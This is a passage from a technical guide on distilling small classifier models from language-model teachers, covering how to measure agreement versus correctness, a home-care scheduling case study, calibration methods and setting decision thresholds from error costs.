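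Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, apply the same idea to probabilities. The model first reasons about a question twice, independently. After each chain of reasoning, the software adds the words "The correct answer is (" and reads the probabilities of the option letters. The average of the two sets is the target $\bar q$. The same model then sees the question without any reasoning, and training adjusts its probabilities *p* for the first answer token towards the target. For a question with named options, leaving out a weight that balances the question types, the loss is

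$$L = H(\bar q, p) + \kappa\,D(p_0\,\|\,p)$$

where *H* is the cross-entropy between the two distributions and $p_0$ is the model's readout before training. The second term, with κ usually at 0.05, discourages the model from drifting far from its original answers.

Training doesn't use correct answers, so any question with a fixed set of options can serve as training data. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on 39,279 such questions to make SII-Decision-27B, an open general decision model that takes about 0.11 seconds per question. It scored 79.2% on their benchmark of 36 datasets. Jev scored 78.4%, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.5% with reasoning and 73.8% when it wrote its answer without reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version of SII-Decision scored 71.9%, slightly above its base model with reasoning.

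Probabilities read after reasoning are overconfident, and averaging two reasoning chains corrects this only when the chains disagree. SII-Decision-27B still had the best calibration of the 25 configurations tested, probably because training on thousands of similar questions makes its probabilities less extreme.

### What a single pass cannot absorb

The overall score does not show how much the results differed between tasks. SII-Decision-27B recovered most of the improvement that reasoning gave its base model on recognising intents, classifying emotions and judging harmful requests, but a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which contain difficult science and professional questions. Duan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to weigh evidence for each option in a single pass, but not to carry out a calculation with intermediate results.

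This fits how the networks work. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation in which each step depends on the previous one can need more layers than the network has. Written reasoning avoids this because the model writes each result into the text, which becomes input to the next pass. A small student usually has fewer layers than its teacher, so it will probably reach this limit sooner.

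For the support desk, deciding whether an angry message about a failed payment is mainly about the payment or the software requires weighing the evidence in the message. Adding up three partial refunds, subtracting the total from the invoice and comparing the result with a limit is a calculation, and belongs in code for the same reason as the refund dates.

A student can also appear to have learned a calculation when it has learned only the form of the question. In earlier experiments, Duan and colleagues found that gains from training on questions made from templates did not carry over to real questions. Jeff's largest model improved from 53.4 to 76.1 on OpenDecisions' counting questions, but its training data included questions from the same generator, so the improvement may not extend to counting in general. This matters less for a student with only one task, as long as the live cases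 keep the same form as the training questions.

Before training, a desk can have the teacher answer a few hundred tickets with and without reasoning, then read those where the answers differ to see whether the teacher mostly uses reasoning to notice overlooked details or to do calculations. These tickets are also the most useful for training. Duan and colleagues added science questions written by Qwen3.8-27B, but these contributed little because the model already answered them correctly without reasoning.

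### Labelling when there are sixty categories

Some teachers need more computation when the list of possible answers is long. *Student-Guided Teacher Distillation for Efficient LLM Task Routing* (Wu, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built at PayPal that sorts requests into 60 kinds of task. The teacher, a version of the encoder DeBERTa, predicts whether a statement such as "The user's task is debugging" follows from the request. It processes each category separately, so labeling a request takes 60 passes. The student, a smaller encoder called ModernBERT with a 60-way head, scores every category in one pass.

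They therefore let a partly trained student narrow the list. It picks the *k* likeliest categories, the teacher scores only those, and the new labels train the next version of the student. With *k* at 8, the teacher does 8 passes per request rather than 60. The method depends on coverage, the share of requests for which the teacher's preferred category is on the student's list:

| Sample | Top 4 (%) | Top 8 (%) | Top 16 (%) |
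|---|---|---|---|
| 300 hand-written requests | 74.3 | 84.3 | 91.3 |
| 40 software requests | 80.0 | 92.5 | 100 |

At *k* = 8, about 8% to 16% of the labels would differ from what the teacher would have chosen from the full list. These errors are systematic. If the student regularly leaves out a category, the teacher cannot choose it, and the next student learns the same omission. Having the teacher score all 60 categories for a random sample of requests would expose such gaps.

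The shortened list also distorts the soft labels. Suppose the teacher would give three categories probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and share the remaining 0.2 among the other 57. If it scores only the top three and the software fills in zeros for the rest, the three probabilities become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the student learns to give the other 57 a probability of zero. Wu and colleagues made this mistake in earlier training runs. They now use shortened lists only for hard labels, and apply the divergence term only where the teacher has scored every category.

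The benefit of the procedure is still uncertain. The best student agreed with the teacher on 155 of 200 test requests (77.5%), and a version trained on top-8 labels agreed on 150, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training settings had a larger effect than the labelling method. Training the same earlier student further on the same 2,218 fully scored examples gave 71.5% agreement in one run and 77.5% in another, which used a single pass through the data and a very low learning rate. The researchers have not yet measured how much labelling cost the method saves. A large language model reads all the options in one prompt, so with that kind of teacher the method would only shorten the prompt, which would save almost nothing for a desk with four teams.

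## Checking agreement with the teacher and correctness

PayPal's student router gave the same answer as its teacher on 77.5% of test requests. That figure doesn't show how often either model was right. A team needs to measure both agreement and correctness, because a student that closely matches a poor teacher can be right less often than one that loosely matches a good teacher.

### Two different measurements

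Agreement compares the student with the teacher, while correctness compares it with a standard that doesn't depend on the teacher, such as labels from people who know the desk's rules. Makers of medical tests face the same problem when they compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US regulator of medical devices, warns that "two tests could agree and both be wrong". In its example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%, but a reliable reference shows that both are wrong on seven of those 211. The new test is right on eight of the nine patients where they differ.

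If $a_T$ and $a_S$ are the correctness of the teacher and the student, then

$$a_S = a_T + b - c$$

where *b* is the share of cases that only the student gets right and *c* the share that only the teacher gets right. Both kinds of case are disagreements, so a student with 95% agreement can be at most 5 points better or worse than its teacher. High agreement is therefore reassuring only if the team knows how good the teacher is.

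*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes training several small students to filter harmful prompts. The teacher, the open-weight model Llama Guard 3 8B, sorted about 97,000 prompts into seven categories of harm, and the students were trained on its labels. The researchers then tested every model on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from other sources. Llama Guard scored highest of the candidate teachers, but its macro-F1 was only 0.517, so a student that copied it perfectly would get the same score.

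Their test set includes 600 harmless prompts. The smallest text-generating student flagged about 23 (3.8%), and the teacher flagged about 29 (4.8%). A difference of six prompts could easily be chance. But if the teacher had supplied the labels, its false-alarm rate would have been zero by definition, and the student would have been marked wrong each time it avoided one of the teacher's false alarms.

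### Students that score well while copying poorly

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a student improves because it reproduces its teacher, as early work on distillation often assumed. The students were image classifiers trained only on the teacher's probabilities. In one experiment, the student had the same structure as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. On photographs in 100 categories, the student's agreement with the teacher stayed below 80% even with the largest training set. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than the teacher. Adding images made it a better copy but less accurate, which makes sense because a perfect copy would be only as accurate as the teacher.

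But when the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, which was clearly more accurate than a single network, students that copied it more closely tended to be more accurate, though not in every comparison. Students failed to copy their teachers mostly because of the training process. In a test with a smaller network, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. It matched on nearly 100% only when the researchers set its starting weights near the teacher's final weights.

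Agreement also needs a baseline, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. A model with 95% accuracy and one with 75% must agree on at least 70% of cases. To get a baseline, Stanton and colleagues trained control students on a different teacher. These often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own student did. Much of the student's agreement therefore did not come from copying its teacher.

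Later research on language models also found only a weak link between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found no significant correlation between the two on mathematics tasks. They also report that good students often did not follow the teacher's reasoning, but they measured this by overlap in wording, which gives a low score to a student that makes the same argument in different words.

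Students pick up their teacher's particular mistakes. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained five small networks with each of six teachers to recognise particle sprays from top quarks. In all 30 pairs, the student repeated more of the teacher's false alarms than the same network did when trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a spray, students tended to give the same answer as their own teacher.

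Distillation still removed many more false alarms than it added. But the students did worse than networks trained without a teacher on the top-quark sprays the teacher was least confident about. These students also learned from the true answers, which had a 30% weight in the loss. Without that correction, a ticket router trained only on its teacher's answers will probably inherit more of the teacher's mistakes.

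### How a student can outdo its teacher

A student that learns its teacher's usual answers avoids the teacher's random errors, but this only helps where the usual answer is right. According to a theoretical analysis in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), for a student to predict correctly from noisy labels, the right label must be more common than every wrong label by a certain margin among the cases in each class. A teacher that sends most tax invoices to sales fails this condition for tax invoices, even if it is accurate elsewhere.

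In a chess project, random and systematic errors behaved differently in the same student. For *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) had Gemma-4-31B describe the style of play in about 3 million records, each covering one player's side of a game, and trained a 1-billion-parameter student to write similar descriptions. The student's agreement with the teacher scored 106%, on a scale where 100% is the teacher's agreement with its own second attempt. The score could exceed 100% because the student always wrote the most likely description, while the teacher's descriptions varied between attempts. But 4.5% of the student's descriptions contradicted the game, for example by mentioning a sacrifice that never happened, about the same rate as the teacher's.

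Badanin then retrained the student on only the 80% of the teacher's records in which a program found no contradictions, and the student's error rate fell to 0.5%. The program compared five kinds of claim with facts computed from the moves, so it did not depend on the teacher's opinion. However, the same program also scored the student, so the improvement is certain only for those five kinds of claim. Badanin also added labels from a less careful second teacher, filtered in the same way, but the student did not improve because the program missed that teacher's other made-up claims.

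### The home-care case

Wang's home-care student is the most useful case here because it has both a measure of agreement and judgements from a human expert. The teacher, GPT-5.4-nano, decides whether to contact a caregiver about a shift, one caregiver at a time. Wang used a language model rather than fixed rules because the records contain free text, gaps and contradictions, and agencies differ on what counts as a conflict.

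An early version of the prompt approved 2 of 49 caregivers, and a one-line change raised that to 40. Wang waited until the policy's behaviour was stable before training students on 11,621 recorded decisions. Wang held out whole batches of decisions for testing, so that caregivers considered for the same shift did not appear in both the training and the test data.

The student, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, gave the recorded answer in 803 of 880 test cases, an agreement of 0.913. Before training, the same model scored 0.774 on the cases it answered but gave no usable answer in 23% of cases. Counting those as disagreements lowers its score to about 0.59.

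The 880 cases come from a test set of 1,604, and Wang left out the rest because their prompts were too long for the test set-up. The results therefore provide little evidence about the longest 45% of cases. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it will be in use, and long records may well be more difficult.

A professional scheduler then judged all 77 disagreements and a sample of the agreements, 192 cases in total, without knowing which model had given which answer. The scheduler sided with the student in 48 of the 77 disagreements (62%, 95% confidence interval 51% to 72%) and with the teacher in the other 29. The last column of this table follows from Wang's published error rates.

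| Student | Teacher's recorded decision | Cases | Cases judged | Scheduler would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 568 | 66 | 59 |
| Approve | Reject | 71 | 71 | 46 |
| Reject | Approve | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Reject | Reject | 235 | 49 | 2 |

Disagreements make up 40% of the judged cases but only 9% of all cases. Simply counting right answers among the 192 would put the student at 80% and the teacher at 70%, which is too low for both and exaggerates the difference. The remedy is to weight each group by its real size. If group *k* has $N_k$ of the *N* cases, and the model is right in $c_k$ of the $n_k$ cases judged, its correctness is

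$$\hat a = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\cdot\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Each judged case in the first row represents 8.6 cases, and each in the last row represents 4.8. The student's estimated correctness is 0.888 and the teacher's is 0.866. The difference of 2.2 percentage points equals (48 − 29)/880, so it doesn't depend on the sampled agreements, which affect both estimates equally.

### What the average hides

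The two kinds of error moved in opposite directions.

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.866 | 0.888 |
| Approved, among caregivers the scheduler would reject | 0.199 | 0.273 |
| Rejected, among caregivers the scheduler would approve | 0.098 | 0.024 |

Over the 880 cases, the student made 23 more wrong approvals than the teacher and 42 fewer wrong rejections. It is therefore the better model only if a wrong approval does less than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That may be true if approval only sends a message to check whether the caregiver is free, and a person still confirms the assignment. That assumption would be hard to defend if approval sent the caregiver straight to a client's home.

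The evidence that the student makes more wrong approvals is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Among the disagreements, the student alone wrongly approved 25 cases and the teacher alone wrongly approved 2, a difference very unlikely to be chance. The 48–29 split in the student's favor on accuracy has a p-value of 0.04. That p-value is valid only if the 77 cases are independent, but several may concern the same shift, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

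The agreement figures did not reveal this. The student approved 23.2% of the caregivers the teacher had rejected in the recorded decisions, and the teacher itself approved 21.8% of them when asked again, so the student looked normal. In 71 of the 77 disagreements, the student had approved someone the teacher rejected, although Wang describes the disagreements as mostly wrong rejections, the less harmful kind.

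One likely reason is that the student learns the teacher's usual answer but not how often the teacher departs from it. If the teacher rejects a certain kind of caregiver 30% of the time, a student that always gives the usual answer rejects none of them. The student approved 639 of the 880 caregivers, compared with 574 for the teacher and an estimated 567 for the scheduler. Wang also removed recorded rejections whose reasoning did not name a hard conflict, which may have further biased the training data towards approval.

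The rates are less certain than the differences. The figure of 0.273 depends heavily on the 7 sampled cases in which both models approved someone the scheduler would reject. Extrapolating from them gives about 60 such cases among the 568, but the sample is compatible with roughly 30 to 115. All the labels also come from one person. Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than language models do, even when every caregiver is suitable, so some of the "wrong" approvals may only reflect a scheduler's preference for a short list.

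The student had not yet handled live traffic, and replaying old cases cannot show how schedulers would respond to its longer lists. This example covers only one task and one teacher, so it shows that a student can beat its teacher on average while making a particular error more often, but not how common that is.

### Testing the self-agreement comparison

Wang also asked the teacher to decide 150 of the recorded cases again. It repeated its earlier answer in 109, a self-agreement of 0.727 (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.79). Wang concludes that the student, at 0.913, is more consistent with the recorded decisions than the teacher. A student should often score higher than its teacher on this comparison, but a margin this large is suspicious.

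Suppose the teacher answers each case at random with fixed probabilities, and the recorded and repeated answers are independent draws. Let *m* be the probability of the less likely answer, which varies from case to case. The two draws match with probability

$$(1-m)^2 + m^2 = 1 - 2m(1-m)$$

Averaged over all cases, this equals the self-agreement *s*. With *s* = 0.727, the average of $m(1-m)$ must be 0.1365.

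The best possible student always gives the likelier answer, so its expected agreement is $1-\bar m$, where $\bar m$ is the average of *m*. To find the highest possible agreement, we need the smallest possible $\bar m$. The curve $m(1-m)$ bends downwards, so its average can never exceed its value at the average:

$$0.1365 \le \bar m(1-\bar m)$$

This requires $\bar m$ to be at least 0.163. The student's expected agreement is therefore at most

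$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2} = \frac{1+\sqrt{0.454}}{2} \approx 0.837$$

The student reaches this cap only if the teacher is equally inconsistent on every case. If the teacher instead always gives the same answer on most cases and splits 50/50 on the rest, the best student's agreement is exactly *s*, or 0.727. So a student that always gives the teacher's usual answer should score between 0.727 and 0.837. A student that doesn't answer at random will normally agree with the teacher more often than the teacher agrees with itself, as the chess student did.

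The average $\bar m$ is a Bayes error, the error that no classifier can avoid when the labels are uncertain. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes estimating it from the uncertainty in the labels and using it to spot suspiciously high scores. The student's 0.913 is suspicious by that standard. Even if the true self-agreement were 0.79, the top of its confidence interval, the cap would be 0.88, which is still below the student's interval of 0.89 to 0.93. For the cap to reach 0.913, self-agreement would have to be at least 0.84.

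The recorded and repeated answers probably differ by more than chance. The published rates imply that 29 approvals became rejections on the second run and 12 rejections became approvals. If both runs drew independently from the same probabilities, switches should be about equally common in each direction, and a split this uneven would be unusual.

The filter might explain why the second run contained more rejections than the record, if Wang removed the weaker rejections from the record but not from the second run. But every rejection in the second run included the required wording about a hard conflict. If the original rejections did too, a filter that looked only for that wording would have removed very few of them.

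The provider may instead have changed the model behind the name GPT-5.4-nano between the two runs, or the second run may have used different settings. The student would then have learned to copy the old behaviour, and 0.727 would be a comparison of the old behaviour with the new. The paper does not establish which explanation is right.

A team can avoid this uncertainty by asking the teacher each question twice on the same day, with the same settings and no filtering, and comparing the two answers. For 150 home-care cases, this would cost about a dollar. If the two new answers matched each other 90% of the time, the old figure of 0.727 would mostly reflect a change in the teacher or the data. With more than two possible answers, a simple upper limit on expected agreement is $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the teacher's self-agreement. For a ticket-routing teacher with 97% self-agreement, that limit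 is 98.5%.

### A procedure for the support desk

The desk first sets aside tickets not used in training, keeping all of a customer's messages in either the training set or the held-out set. The student and the teacher both answer these held-out tickets. People who know the routing rules then label some of them without seeing either answer, because seeing one would bias their labels towards it.

The most efficient choice is to label every disagreement, or a large random share if there are too many, plus a random sample of the agreements. With 5,000 tickets and 92% agreement, the desk might label all 400 disagreements and 400 of the 4,600 agreements, then weight the results as in the home-care case. Sampling the agreements separately for each team ensures small teams get enough labels. Rare and serious errors need much larger samples.

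FDA strongly advises against labeling only the disagreements and counting every agreement as correct, and it shows the effect on its 220 patients. Under this method, the new test appears to miss 1 of 46 people who have the condition. It actually misses 7 of 51, because the old test also missed six of those seven and the method counted those agreements as correct. The method can only make agreement look better, and even settling each disagreement with a coin toss would raise the figure.

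The desk should report errors in each direction as well as the overall figure. In another example from the FDA, two new tests each agree with an older test on 96.5% of 572 patients. One is positive for only 67.8% of the patients whom the older test marked positive, and the other for 97.6%. With four teams, the desk would use a four-by-four table of the right team against the student's choice. The table would show how many reports of hacked accounts went to sales, which an overall figure would hide if such reports are rare. It should also include cases where the student gave no usable answer.

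Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. In FDA's example, quadrupling the number of healthy patients and changing nothing else raises overall agreement from 95.9% to 97.5%, but lowers agreement on patients who tested positive on the older test from 90.9% to 76.8%. A desk that put extra hacked-account reports in its test set therefore has to weight them back to their normal frequency before quoting an agreement figure for live traffic.

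At least two people should label each ticket separately, with a third deciding where they disagree. Random errors by a single judge push a result like 48–29 towards an even split. A consistent preference, such as favouring short lists of caregivers, can push it either way, and more labels from the same judge will not reveal it. The desk should also record how often its judges agree. If two experienced colleagues disagree on 10% of tickets, a 2-point difference between student and teacher means little until the desk has clarified the rules for those tickets.

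## Calibrating the probabilities and setting thresholds

The desk's software acts on the student's probabilities, for example by alerting the security team when the chance of a hacked account passes a threshold. For this to work, a probability of 0.9 has to mean roughly nine chances in ten, and the threshold has to reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. Even when the student is highly accurate, its probabilities can be too high or too low, and the threshold can be in the wrong place.

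### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if about 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9 turn out to be positive, about 20% of those at 0.2, and so on. Suppose the student estimates the chance that a ticket reports a hacked account, and the desk later finds out the truth about ten tickets:

| Language | Student's probability | Tickets | Really hacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
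| English | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Spanish | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Spanish | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The desk sorts the tickets into bins by probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of positives, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\bar y_b - \bar p_b\,\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tickets in bin *b*, $\bar y_b$ is the share that were hacked and $\bar p_b$ is the average predicted probability. Four of the five tickets at 0.9 were hacked, as was one of the five at 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.2| = 0.05. When the model chooses among several teams, researchers usually compare only the top probability with how often the top answer is right, which leaves the other probabilities untested.

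A useless model can have a perfect ECE. Five of the ten accounts were hacked, so a model that returned 0.5 for every ticket would score zero. The Brier score penalises such a model because it measures the squared error on each ticket:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a hacked account and 0 otherwise. The student scores 0.165 and the constant model 0.25, and lower is better. (Some studies add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question.)

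The student's low overall ECE hides its poor calibration on Spanish tickets. Half of the Spanish tickets given a probability of 0.9 were hacked, as were half of those given 0.2, so the probabilities did not help separate hacked tickets from the rest. The ECE is 0.35 for Spanish and 0.15 for English. The pooled ECE is lower than both because the student is overconfident in Spanish and underconfident in English, and these errors partly cancel. Ten tickets are far too few to judge a real model. Even a perfectly calibrated model could not have an ECE of zero here, since 90% of the five tickets at 0.9 is 4.5.

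### How much calibration varies

Pooled figures for real models hide similar differences. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Jev's ECE over 279,925 answers to Choice questions was 0.028, which is very good, but 63% of those answers came from three large datasets. The ECE was 0.165 on inference questions that were mostly in African languages and 0.279 on the emotion dataset, though unreliable hashtag labels may account for some of the error on the emotion dataset.

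Calibration can also differ between two tasks in the same specialty. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on examination questions but too high on diagnostic case descriptions, although some of the paper's estimates are based on only 52 cases.

Models of similar accuracy can return very different probabilities. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) tested decisions inside software agents and found that Gemma was right 79% of the time with an average confidence of 0.98, while Clef was right 76% of the time with an average confidence of 0.66. A threshold of 0.9 would accept almost all of Gemma's answers and far fewer of Clef's, so a team that switches models has to set its thresholds again.

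The accuracy of Jev's probabilities also depends on the form of the question. Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, gave Jev 365 questions whose exact probabilities follow from the input, for example from counts or Bayes' rule. Jev's answers were off by 0.08 on average when the question was a Noul, and by 0.24 when it was a Choice between "True" and "False". The Choice answers were typically much too high when the true probability was above one half. A correction curve halved the Choice error to 0.12, but Porcedda fitted and scored it on the same questions, so it may do less well on new ones.

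All of these results concern general models. A student trained on soft labels has a further source of error, because it learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "billing" a probability of 0.9 on a set of tickets, but only 75% of them belong to billing, a student that copies it perfectly will be just as overconfident.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides the finished student's logits by a temperature *T*, as in distillation. The desk chooses the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled tickets held out from training. For the double-charge ticket, with logits of 5, 1, 0 and −1, setting *T* = 2 lowers the probability of billing from 0.973 to 0.789. Billing is still the top answer, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order.

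An ordinary language model's probabilities can need a lot of correction. Before training Gemma 4 31B, Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures of 6.0 for its Choice questions and 7.2 for its yes-or-no questions. The fitted temperatures for the released Jeff model made from it were about 1.5.

For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling can only move probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it. It cannot lower all of them, as a model that answers "yes" too readily would need. Platt scaling adds a shift. It takes the log-odds *z* of the original probability and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

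$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case where *b* is zero and *a* is $1/T$. The shift *b* can also correct for uneven sampling. When a team trains on all its hacked-account tickets but only one in eleven of the others, the correct adjustment is to add log(1/11), or about −2.4, to the log-odds.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compared temperature scaling and Platt scaling on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to fool models that rely on shared words. Gemma4-8B, which wrote its probabilities as text, had an ECE of 0.378. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.168 and Platt scaling to 0.049. For Tev1-0.8B, a small open decision model, both methods cut the ECE from 0.213 to around 0.04. Temperature scaling didn't change that model's answers, 66% of which were right, but it made the probabilities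 match that accuracy more closely.

Neither method can correct a wrong ranking, because the order of the tickets stays the same as long as *a* is positive. If a routine complaint ranks above a real break-in before calibration, it still does afterward. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

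In Li's test of whether a retrieved passage was relevant to a query, the model that was better calibrated after Platt scaling was the less useful filter. Platt scaling, fitted on half of the data for this one kind of decision, reduced Laya's ECE on the other half from 0.22 to 0.027. But Laya's AUROC was only 0.61, and a filter that lost at most 5% of the relevant passages still had to let through 92.4% of all passages. Jev's ECE fell less, from 0.21 to 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.71, and it could meet the same target while letting through 79.8%.

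A single correction also can't fix a model that is underconfident on one subgroup and overconfident on another. In the ten-ticket example, the English probabilities should move towards 0 and 1 and the Spanish ones towards 0.5. The desk would have to fit a separate correction for each language, which requires enough labelled tickets in both. Even once calibrated, the Spanish probabilities would remain uninformative.

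The labels used for fitting have to come from cases that resemble live ones. When Geuter and colleagues applied temperatures from their own calibration set to Jev, its Capability score on OpenDecisions fell from 80.1 to 78.8. Rafe and Das (2026) had more success with labels from the task itself in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, which used Jev to extract facts from police reports of road crashes. Jev's probabilities ranked the reports well but overstated how common most of the facts were. Recalibrating on 2,416 human judgements of the same kind of report cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

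The labels also have to come from people or known outcomes. If the desk fits *a* and *b* to the teacher's answers, a probability of 0.9 will mean that the answer will match the teacher's nine times in ten, and the probability won't account for the teacher's errors. The desk can use the tickets its staff labelled to check correctness, if it weights them back to their normal frequencies and sets some aside for a final test.

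### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm, which is acting on a ticket that didn't need it, and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. If the probability *p* is calibrated, acting costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average and doing nothing costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

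A threshold of 0.5 is right only when a false alarm costs as much as a missed break-in. If a false alarm costs the desk $2 of staff time and a missed break-in costs $100, the threshold is 2/(2 + 100), or about 0.02, so the desk should act on any ticket with more than about a 2% chance of being a break-in.

One training objective that Geuter and colleagues tried follows the same logic. It gives one point for a right answer, subtracts $r$ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for abstaining. The best policy is to answer only when the top probability is at least $r/(1+r)$, which is 0.75 when $r = 3$.

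Miscalibration can reverse a decision. In Porcedda's example, a mistake in either direction carries a loss of 100, and Jev returns a probability of about 0.63. Acting seems to have an expected loss of 37, against 63 for not acting. After the correction, the probability is 0.40, and the expected loss is 60 for acting and 40 for not acting.

With a threshold of 0.02, small errors near zero matter far more than large ones elsewhere. Suppose the student gives 10,000 tickets a probability of 0.01, but 3% of them report real break-ins. The software ignores them all, and the 300 misses cost $30,000. Acting on all 10,000 would have cost $19,400 in false alarms. The error of two percentage points therefore costs the desk $10,600, although an ECE of 0.02 would normally be considered excellent. If the student returned 0.6 for a group of tickets where the true rate was 0.9, the error would cost nothing,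 because the software would act on those tickets anyway.

The desk therefore needs to check calibration close to its threshold. It could label 1,000 tickets that the model gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.03. If those probabilities are well calibrated, about 20 of the tickets should be break-ins. Finding 40 would be strong evidence that the probabilities are too low.

A hosted model may not return enough digits for this. Rafe and Das found that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01, which is larger than the true frequency of several things they were looking for. If Jev rounds to the nearest step, a returned value of 0.02 could stand for anything from 0.015 to 0.025, a range that includes the desk's threshold. A team that runs its own student can avoid the problem by reading the logits directly.

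### What happens at 0.5

Many tools treat a probability above 0.5 as "yes" unless the developer changes the setting. The University of Bonn's evaluation tested Jev on detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a language model. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev raised no false alarms but caught only half of the attacks (30 of 60, inferred from the published accuracy). Its AUROC was 0.982, which means it ranked nearly every attack above nearly every harmless text, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks with few false alarms. The test had only 116 examples, so the exact rates are uncertain.

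Jev made the opposite mistake, overestimating the probability of "yes", when a request contained many yes-or-no questions about rare things. Across three such datasets, its average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but the right answer was "yes" only 4.1% of the time. In one dataset, the task is to identify which of eight kinds of unfair term appear in a sentence from a website's terms of service. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind, using 1,000 other examples, raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. In another, which covers 28 emotions, the median chosen threshold was 0.86.

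Such high values are a sign of miscalibration, because with calibrated probabilities the threshold that maximises F1 is half of the best attainable F1, so it can't exceed 0.5. Maximising F1 also doesn't account for how bad each kind of mistake is. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, a desk should choose the threshold that minimises the total harm from mistakes on its labelled tickets, or recalibrate the probabilities and use the formula.

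Tuning the threshold doesn't always help. It lowered Qwen3.8-27B's F1 from 0.743 to 0.726 at detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Tuning also can't fix a weak ranking, such as Jev's on void contract clauses.

### The confidence field

Many decision models return a "confidence" value next to the probabilities, which looks like the natural number to compare with a threshold. In Ollama's ticket example, it measured only how concentrated the probabilities were. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* shows that four open models all calculate it in this way:

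$$c = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln K}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where *K* is the number of options and *H* the entropy. On all 600 answers checked, the returned value matched this formula to within the computer's rounding error.

In one example, a model assigns probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 to three levels of urgency for a patient's case. The entropy is 0.404 and the maximum for three levels is ln 3, or 1.099, so the confidence is 1 − 0.404/1.099 = 0.632. A developer could misread this as a 63% chance of being right, when the model's own estimate is 90%, and neither figure measures how often such answers are actually right.

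Other models calculate confidence differently. For Jev, *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives the documented formula as

$$c = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

and Clef-27B uses the same one. For the patient above, it gives 0.844. A rule to act when confidence exceeds 0.8 would therefore act with one model and hold back with another, although both returned identical probabilities. This formula also depends on the number of options. A top probability of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.47 with four teams and 0.50 with five, so adding a team changes the meaning of an existing threshold.

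The entropy version can also be worse at detecting mistakes, because it depends partly on how the model splits the remaining probability among the options it didn't choose. On HANS, Tev1-0.8B's top probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.589 for its confidence value. It is safer to ignore the confidence field and set thresholds on the probabilities.

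### Jeff's adjusted probabilities

Software can also change the probabilities before the caller sees them. Jeff's serving code takes any yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and moves it to the nearer of 0.199 and 0.801. Geuter and colleagues describe the rule but don't explain it. JevBench, a leaderboard that includes Jeff, scores yes-or-no answers with an abstention band, so the rule may be meant to keep Jeff's answers out of that band.

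The rule makes every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 behave like 0.5. If a false alarm costs $3 and a miss costs $7, for example, the right threshold is 0.3. A ticket with a probability of 0.35 should then trigger the action, since acting costs $1.95 on average and doing nothing costs $2.45. But the software receives 0.199 and does nothing, and it would still do nothing if the threshold were lowered to 0.25.

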